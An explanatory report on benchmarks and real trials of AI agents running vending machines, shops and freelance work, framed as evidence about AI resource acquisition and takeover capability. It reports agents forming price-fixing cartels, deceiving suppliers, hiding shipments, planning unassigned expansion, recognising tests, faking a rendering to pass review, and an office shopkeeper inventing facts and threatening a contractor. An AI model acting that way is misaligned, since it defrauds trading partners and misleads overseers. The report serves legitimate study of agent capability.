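Earning money lawfully usually means doing ordinary things correctly for months, whereas stealing from a flawed smart contract can take minutes. An agent that can rent a server may still forget to reorder stock. Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep up this routine work. A program plays the customers and suppliers while the agent tries to make its money grow. Other tests give agents freelance projects that people have already completed, so each success has a known price.

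### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which later ran the office shop with Anthropic. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email and sets prices. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o replies in its place, using information about that wholesaler from the web. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

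The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, the cash still in the machine and its unsold stock valued at the wholesale price.

A formula plays the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets the base sales per day, a reference price and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose a can of cola has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −2, and the agent charges $2.50. These numbers are invented, and the price step uses the simplest formula that fits the paper's description. One day's sales then work out as follows:

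1. The price is 25% above the reference price, so sales fall by 50%, from 10 to 5.
2. It is a sunny Saturday in June. Multipliers of 1.4 for the day, 1.1 for the month and 1.2 for the weather raise sales to 9.2.
3. The machine offers too many different products, which confuses customers. A multiplier of 0.9 lowers sales to 8.3.
4. Random noise takes off 0.6, and the result rounds to 8.
5. The machine contains only six cans, so it sells six.

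If a can costs $1 wholesale, the agent makes $9 that day, before the fee. With enough cans in the machine, it would have sold eight and made $12. At $2 a can, it would have sold 16 and made $16. The agent can't see the formula, so it has to work out from its sales that a lower price and a fuller machine would earn more.

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93, though its worst run ended at $476 and it sold nothing in at least one run. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with an average of $906.86. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and reached $844.05, more than any of the other seven models averaged. One session is weak evidence of how well people do in general, but the person thought they were very unlikely to ever go bankrupt, and every model had runs that failed.

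Net worth also overstates how much money the best models could spend, because it includes unsold stock, which an agent can't use to rent a server. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom.

Backlund and Petersson argue that the benchmark also tests the ability to acquire capital, which they call "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". It tests part of that ability, because the agent has to turn money into more money by its own decisions. But the agent never has to find the first $500, a machine, a place to put it or an account that wholesalers can charge. Agents using GPT-4o mini sold far fewer products when they started with only $100, since they had less time to place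 an order before fees used up their cash. Raising the starting balance to $2,500 increased sales only slightly, and the results varied too much for a clear conclusion. One machine can sell only a limited amount, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent could put a larger sum to use.

### How the agents broke down

Most breakdowns began with a trivial mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected date, and the agent tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had come. The attempt produced an error. A person would have waited a few hours and checked again, but the agents often did something much stranger:

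- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. The deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary text, without using the format that would carry them out, and went on like this for about 1,300 messages.
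- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

Agents rarely recovered. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced hundreds of useless messages before it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

A human could probably have rescued many of these runs with one sentence, such as "check the storeroom again this afternoon". A trial with helpful staff could therefore hide this weakness completely, but an agent operating outside its developer's control would have nobody to correct it.

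The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, plus whatever they looked up in their notes. Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context window does not explain the breakdowns by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled up. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than those with a smaller one.

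They also report a correlation of only 0.167, across the nine models, between the day the window filled up and the day sales stopped. This is their weakest evidence, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window was full, and without it the correlation is about 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't prove that full windows cause breakdowns, since a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both points later. The long delay and the experiment with window sizes are more convincing. They make it unlikely that a full window alone makes agents collapse, but losing old information could still have contributed.

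### A full year, with competitors

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a second version that lasts a simulated year. The score is now the bank balance alone, so hoarding stock no longer helps. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,514.70, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then put GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428. Each figure averages only five or six runs, so small gaps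 such as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 mean little.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. That is an estimate of what is possible, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the best agents.

Running the model also costs money, which the first version's score ignored but *Vending-Bench 2* may count. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary on a third-party website, says the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If Andon Labs deducts this charge from the balance, the new score is closer to the break-even condition, though the price of computation is invented.

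In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games Andon Labs reported in September, but its average balance was $10,530, about 27% less than it made alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also made less than in their solo runs. An agent's solo balance therefore probably overstates what it would earn in a market with capable rivals.

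The agents have also tried to avoid competing. In the February games, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Inc. Russia describes a similar episode from the summer involving GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 immediately. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Over six games, Opus broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

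Andon Labs found no collusion in the September games, but all three agents deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

Cheating may be more profitable in a simulation than in a real market. Inc. Russia notes that the management in the summer games accepted complaints but never acted on them. A real wholesaler could stop deliveries or sue, and a competition authority could fine the whole cartel.

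Opus 5 also tried to expand. It began selling goods wholesale to its competitors, with discounts for those that kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and it planned to install a second machine although its task was to run one. This is more relevant to resource acquisition than a high balance, because the agent was looking for ways to grow beyond its assigned business. However, this is only an anecdote from a simulation, and the agents knew they were in one.

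Recognising the simulation can also change how an agent performs. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report about a post by Andon Labs, describes a year in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. The agent recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, but it came only 12th. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

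The agent's suspicion may have cost it money, but it also bargained poorly, so we can't tell from the report how much. Either way, its balance is a poor estimate of what it would earn from a real machine. Lukas Petersson argues that researchers still shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation, because nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish a game from real life as people do.

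### Twenty machines

Neither version of the test lets an agent build up a chain of machines. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 machines at factories, campuses, offices and other sites, plus one shared warehouse. The agent had 40,000 yuan and 180 simulated days. It chose from 1,372 products, which took about three days to arrive and could expire. Each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan, so to do well, the agent had to avoid both empty shelves and unnecessary trips.

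The researchers compared five models with a simple program that follows fixed rules. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, weighs the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock, refills the machines every week, and tests small price changes. The table gives the average final net assets, counting unexpired stock at cost, and the gain per dollar spent on running the model.

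| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar of model costs (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs by AI agents made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program. The program was built to do only this job, and it multiplied its money by five, so profit in a business like this evidently doesn't require a general ability to gather resources. Doing worse than such a specialized program is also weak evidence that an agent lacks that ability.

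At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, even GPT-6.1 Sol gained well over 100 times what it cost to run, so an agent in this simulation would easily meet the break-even condition. That result depends on starting with 20 machines and a warehouse, and the simulated costs don't include repairs, theft or tax.

Shi and colleagues based the customers on real sales of about 220,000 items from 99 machines. The simulation's total sales were within 0.7% of the real total for weeks of data they had held back for testing. They assumed how customers respond to prices and did not test that assumption. The simulation is therefore more reliable for predicting what people buy than what happens when an agent raises its prices.

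The breakdowns were less dramatic than in 2025, but agents still failed to learn from their mistakes. Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four items to a machine. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out stock it didn't have, corrected the error, and repeated the original request five days later.

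Growth was slower in the late period than in the early period in 13 of the 15 runs. The agents' mistakes may explain some of the slowdown, but the agents also couldn't use their profits to buy more machines, so even a perfect operator would eventually run out of profitable ways to spend its money. *AutoVend* tests whether an agent can manage a business larger than a single machine, but not whether it could have built that business itself.

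Among other recent benchmarks, *RetailBench* simulates a supermarket, *MerchantBench* an online shop, and *E-Commerce Bench* up to four online shops with shared stock. They let researchers test a wider range of commercial skills, but they too start by giving the agent a business to run.

### Freelance projects

Freelancing takes much less capital than running a shop, so it is a more plausible way for an agent with little money to start earning. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could do freelance work well enough to sell it. They collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the files needed to do the work, the professional's finished version and the price.

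The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. A few cost far more, which raises the average price to $632.60. The projects were worth $143,991 in total.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets a project's brief and files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

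The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83%. Those scores correspond to 51 and 50 projects, so the difference between them is negligible. The increase since 2025 is much too large to dismiss, although better scaffolding and bigger budgets account for part of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises their work before they submit it.

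The index also reports "dollars earned", the total price of the projects an agent completed successfully. No client paid the agent anything, and the total doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent. The July results allow a rough estimate of whether such work could be profitable. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, an agent that always spent the full amount would pay about $950 for each success, while the average project was priced at $632.60. To break even, it would have to spend less than about $100 per attempt on average. If it succeeded only at projects with the median price, that limit would fall to about $32.

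Fable 5 may have spent well below the cap, which the researchers chose so that not too many projects would reach it. It is also unclear whether the projects it completed were cheap or expensive. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful at projects that took people longer. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some jobs that take people hours.

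An agent that disappointed more than four out of five clients would soon run out of them, even if it made a profit on paper. It would do much better if it could recognise its failures and decline those jobs, but agents tend to overrate their own work. An automated judge overrated it too. The researchers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but when they tried it on newer ones, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. Tests that use AI to play the customer could overstate earnings in the same way, although a careless human client might also have paid for the picture.

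The index could also underestimate what an agent might earn, because some clients would accept work worse than a professional's if it were much cheaper. But the prices come from a market in which people did the work. Once many agents can design a passable logo, nobody will have to pay $200 for one, so an agent's income could fall even as its success rate rises.

Opus 5.5 has the highest score on the freelance index, but it made $9,235 from the simulated vending machine, over $6,000 less than GPT-6 Astra and less than the older Opus 5. Producing a good floor plan and bargaining with a drinks supplier may require different skills, which is a reason to doubt that either test measures a general ability to make money.

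Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and the agent receives a brief containing everything it needs. A freelancer also has to find clients, persuade them to choose a newcomer, ask what they really want and chase late payments. An agent working alone would have to do all of this, and it might have to get past a platform's identity check before it could bid for its first job.

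## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper in an office

Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a real office shop partly to see how it would handle customers who ask for things like a staff discount or a cube of tungsten. Customers in a simulated vending business follow a formula and don't make such requests. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that simulated tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure.

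The shop lost money in the spring of 2025 and made a steady weekly profit from October. The model, the tools and the customers' behaviour all changed between those dates, and people did much of the work throughout. The shift to profit therefore does not by itself show a rapid gain in the ability to acquire resources.

### The first phase

The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Its first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic nicknamed it Claudius. The shop had no lock, so customers helped themselves and paid by phone, and Claudius could not detect theft. It could sell things other than snacks, but its instructions were not to order far more than the shop could hold.

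Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so none of the agent's emails reached an outside company. Vedomosti reports that the researchers kept the agent away from real suppliers because they feared unwanted consequences. It also reports that the agent tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States.

GPT-4o played the wholesalers in Vending-Bench, the earlier simulation, while in Project Vend people played them and then obtained actual goods. The customers and their money were real, but the agent never had to persuade an unfamiliar supplier to do business with it.

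The AI shopkeeper priced items badly but did some other parts of the job competently. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when somebody asked for Chocomel, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink; the six-pack costs $15 online in the US. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, giving up a profit of about $85. Another employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a trend of orders for heavy metal objects. The agent priced these without research and sold them at a loss. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large purchase of metal cubes.

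The agent also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. If they all used the discount, the shop would be cutting its prices by almost 25% overall. If a drink cost the shop $2 and was marked up 30% to $2.60, the discount would lower its price to $1.95, a loss of five cents. The agent agreed with the employee and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

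Other mistakes were smaller:

- For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that contained the same drink for free, and didn't change the price when a customer mentioned this.
- It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.
- It gave away several items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

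Missing information explains some of this. The inventory system didn't show what the shop had paid for each item, so the agent could price a cube below cost without being warned. But it could have searched for the cost of a cube. Better records wouldn't have helped with the Irn-Bru, because the customer had stated the price and a quick search would have found the cost.

### The identity episode

On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons.

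The next morning, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, it stopped claiming to be a person.

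Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The set-up was somewhat deceptive, and the agent had discovered that it was using Slack when its instructions had mentioned email, which may have contributed. But agents in Vending-Bench broke down in similarly strange ways, so the office set-up probably wasn't the only cause.

The agent's threat to replace Andon Labs matters more for resource acquisition than the blazer does. Andon Labs supplied all the shop's stock and labour, and the agent made the threat because of a conversation it had imagined. A real contractor might have taken the threat seriously and left.

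### Losses that people prevented

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. The company had used six different models, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

One intervention followed a "Happy Hour" in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and when a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he had just bought. By the agent's count, he still had almost $49,000 of credit. The agent later calculated that the goods ordered during Happy Hour would cost about $493,345,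 against revenue of $40.

The shop never had to pay this sum. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. In another incident, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent never bought the laptops because a person had to make the final purchase.

An unsupervised shop that honoured such deals would have gone bankrupt, but with supervision they may barely affect its accounts. This help isn't unusual, since a human manager would also stop a new employee from selling a car for a dollar. But it means that a supervised shop can be profitable even if its agent makes decisions that would ruin an independent one.

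### The second phase

Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. In this phase the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which Anthropic had trained specially for shopkeeping. It had two machines in San Francisco and had opened others in New York and London.

The agent also had much better tools. A customer database helped it keep track of orders, suppliers and deliveries, and the inventory system always displayed what each item had cost. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, and it could set itself reminders. Anthropic also changed its instructions so that it had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A request for a metal cube could now go roughly as follows:

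1. The agent looks up what suppliers charge and how long they take to deliver.
2. It quotes the customer a price above the cost.
3. It sends a payment link, so that the customer pays before the shop spends anything.
4. It asks a person to approve and make the purchase, because it has no payment interface of its own.
5. People deliver the cube.

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They raised prices and lengthened delivery estimates, but made both more realistic. They also reduced the need for good judgement, because the procedure required the agent to look up prices.

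The Anthropic team also added a CEO, Seymour Cash, which was another agent built on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and discussed strategy with the shopkeeper on Slack. In one message, it said that all financial decisions needed its approval and banned margins below 50%. The same message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is small, but the team had added the CEO partly to impose financial discipline.

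After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. For items of the same price, one full refund loses the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts, so the shop may have saved little or nothing. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying totals, but it suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the CEO.

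The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. Because they ran on the same model, they had many of the same weaknesses, and one was a poor check on the other. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, including a branded stress ball that became its most popular product.

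### Why profits improved

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly profits, which is the best published record of the change. The chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October to December. Stress balls had a margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them made a 50% loss.

The Decoder attributes the improvement mainly to procedures and tools. These probably helped a lot, since early losses came from prices set without research and the new procedure required research. But the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them and how much from the newer models. Anthropic kept adjusting the system and says there was no clean break between the phases. To measure the effect of the tools, Anthropic would have needed to run the old model with the new tools, or the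 new model with the old tools, with similar customers.

By the second phase, Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have raised profits even if neither the model nor the tools had improved. Certain tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier to achieve after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. It is unclear whether the shop's accounts include the cost of the machine.

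The agents still made serious errors that had little to do with pricing. An employee asked the shopkeeper to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the CEO agent proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price in January was higher, and the employee would pay it if the price was lower. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. In response to reports of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also believed a baseless claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new CEO. The people running the project had to take back control.

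Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. Without it, an agent might have signed the onion contract and left Mihir in charge. The profits are good evidence that a model with suitable procedures can buy office goods and sell them for more than they cost, but weaker evidence that it could run the business alone.

### The newsroom trial

According to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), Anthropic lent a machine to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom because it wanted customers who would put more pressure on the agent. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. It had more freedom to spend than the agent in Anthropic's office.

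Reporters talked the AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) lists a PlayStation 5 and a live fish among the items it gave away. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the AI at one point announced that everything in the machine was free, and that the organisers ended the trial after three weeks.

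Slashdot's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, while the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts it at over $1,000. The OECD's figure comes from an AI-generated summary that covers machines in both offices and newsrooms, so it may include other losses. It is also unclear how much the agent was to blame. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't work as intended.

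The reporters were trying to break the shop and would have a good story if they succeeded. Commuters buying water at a station would probably be much easier customers, so the trial is a poor guide to what the agent would lose there. But it does show how fragile the profits in Anthropic's office could be, since adding customers determined to get free goods was enough to bankrupt a similar agent.

This weakness is relevant to takeover capability because an AI system gathering money against people's wishes would face scammers who want its money and investigators who want to stop it. An agent that gives away its stock when a customer invents a good enough reason would have trouble keeping what it earned.

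### Later claims and a different kind of market

Andon Labs is now much more positive about the office shop. In an interview for *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson said that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he didn't think humans could do much better. His description of the first six months fits the profits from October. But he runs the company that built the shop, and the interview includes no financial accounts or comparison with a human shopkeeper.

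Lichtenberg also describes a short test of a newer agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a Fortune conference. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trick it. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a fake letter of official approval on a hotel's letterhead. This suggests that agents have become harder to fool, but Vendo's job was to buy things, so nobody could test whether it would sell at a loss.

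Vendo had trouble with routine work instead. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the supplies arrived barely in time. Petersson said it worked very well on a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for many things at once. A larger business would produce many more simultaneous requests, so this weakness could limit an agent's growth even if it never fell for a trick.

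Anthropic also tested agents as negotiators in *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents then posted items and bargained on Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

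Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing items that sold more than once, it estimated that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

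Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices they got, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. Using a better model did make a difference. These results are consistent with the benefits of procedures in the office shop, because a price check gives an agent new information that an instruction to be tough does not.

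The evidence that better models get more money is cleaner in Project Deal than in the shop, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But the two versions with mixed models were simulations, though the items and the owners' preferences were real. Even in the real version, the agents never held any money. Employees supplied the goods, and Anthropic settled the balances afterwards with gift cards. The agents also traded with the agents of their owners' colleagues, and nobody was trying to cheat them.

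### Does training to be helpful explain the losses?

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training Claude to be helpful. A model that has learned to satisfy users tends to agree when a user asks for a discount. Andon Labs found the same tendency to please in all its agents, including some that used OpenAI's models. Reminding the agents of their profit goal helped to counteract it.

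This explains the discounts, the refunds and much of Happy Hour, and it may also explain some of the invented facts. Almost every case of deception that Andon Labs found involved an agent making something up to please a customer. GPT-5, for example, described in detail a tool it didn't have for filling Amazon shopping carts. The imaginary Venmo account could be similar, since customers needed somewhere to send their money.

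Helpfulness doesn't explain why the agent ignored the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, because accepting it would have pleased the customer and made a profit. It only partly explains the $1 Cybertruck, because a helpful human assistant would know that the shop couldn't supply one. Andon Labs also blames a lack of general reasoning.

The loss's relevance to future agents depends on how much of it came from the model's helpfulness. If a model can make a profit but is too generous, a developer might change that with further training. Anthropic suggests reinforcement learning, which would reward the model for sound business decisions. In Andon Labs' later simulated games, agents were willing to fix prices and deceive suppliers, so excessive generosity doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models. Making a model less generous would help less if it also lacks judgement.

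Project Vend never compared an ordinary model with one trained for business, so the first phase's losses are fairly weak evidence that Sonnet 3.7 lacked the ability to run a shop, and even weaker evidence about its successors. After that phase, Anthropic predicted that better tools and models would fix many of the failures. The later profits support this prediction but don't show whether the tools or the models mattered more.

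### What the accounts leave out

Much of the shop's labour was free and its customers were staff, so its profits may not show how well it would do as an ordinary business. Having staff as customers both helped and hurt it. Employees of an AI company are unusually keen to buy things like branded stress balls from an AI, and they were already in the building, so the shop didn't have to attract them. But they also spent months trying to trick it. They probably made the early results worse than an ordinary shop's, and the later results better once they had lost interest in haggling.

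The experimenters provided the opening balance and the equipment. The later income still counts mostly as earnings, since customers paid for goods they wanted, but it doesn't show that the agent could have raised the starting money itself.

In Anthropic's office, the agent could cut prices and grant store credit by itself but couldn't pay suppliers, so it never had full custody of the shop's money. The newsroom agent, with its $80 limit, came closer. Anthropic's more recent commercial products keep a similar division. Its September 2026 blueprint for shopping and merchant agents leaves payment and checkout to retailers and partners such as Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet*.

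Some kinds of human help would be much easier to replace than others. An agent with money could hire someone to stack shelves. The procedures were hard to develop, but another agent could copy them very easily. Rescue from bad decisions is the hardest to replace, because an agent has to recognise that it needs rescuing before it can pay for help.

Whether revenue covered all the costs is unknown. Anthropic reports product margins, but not how much it cost to run the models or how much time its staff and Andon Labs spent on the shop.

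In one message, the CEO agent reported revenue of $408.75 for a day, about twice its target. With a margin of 40%, the shop would have made about $164 on those sales. If people spent five hours that day on deliveries, purchases and corrections, at $30 an hour, their work would have cost $150, leaving about $14 for computation, rent and everything else. On a day when sales only met the target, the shop would have lost about $71 before those other expenses. The hours, the wage and the margin are assumptions, but a shop this small could easily report a profit every week and still fail the break-even condition.

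## Andon Market and the Stockholm café: AI managers with leases and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Later that month, the company opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. The shop still wasn't profitable in September, and neither was the café in November.

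Both businesses pay rent and wages for regular staff, costs the earlier office shop in Project Vend largely avoided. Luna and Mona also recruited and managed the staff, so these trials may be better evidence about whether AI agents can obtain human labour than about whether they can make money.

### Who did what at Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer. Rent for the full term comes to $270,000, and Luna's budget would have covered just over 13 months of it if spent only on rent. Andon Labs owes the rest whatever happens to the budget. The company also obtained the permits and is the legal employer of the two workers, who have guaranteed pay. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people at the company handle the worker's wages when Luna cancels a shift.

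Luna chose the stock, the suppliers, the prices and the opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also arranged rubbish collection and a security system, and held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A separate system checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if Luna breaks a rule.

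Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

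Both accounts could be accurate. Luna makes the commercial decisions, but its staff quietly correct some of the bad ones.

### The first five months

Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work, SFist (2026) reported. It also bought too many scented candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

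The Ukrainian summary puts the shop's loss in April at about $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent about that much. Spending is not the same as a loss, since some of the money may have gone on stock that the shop could still sell.

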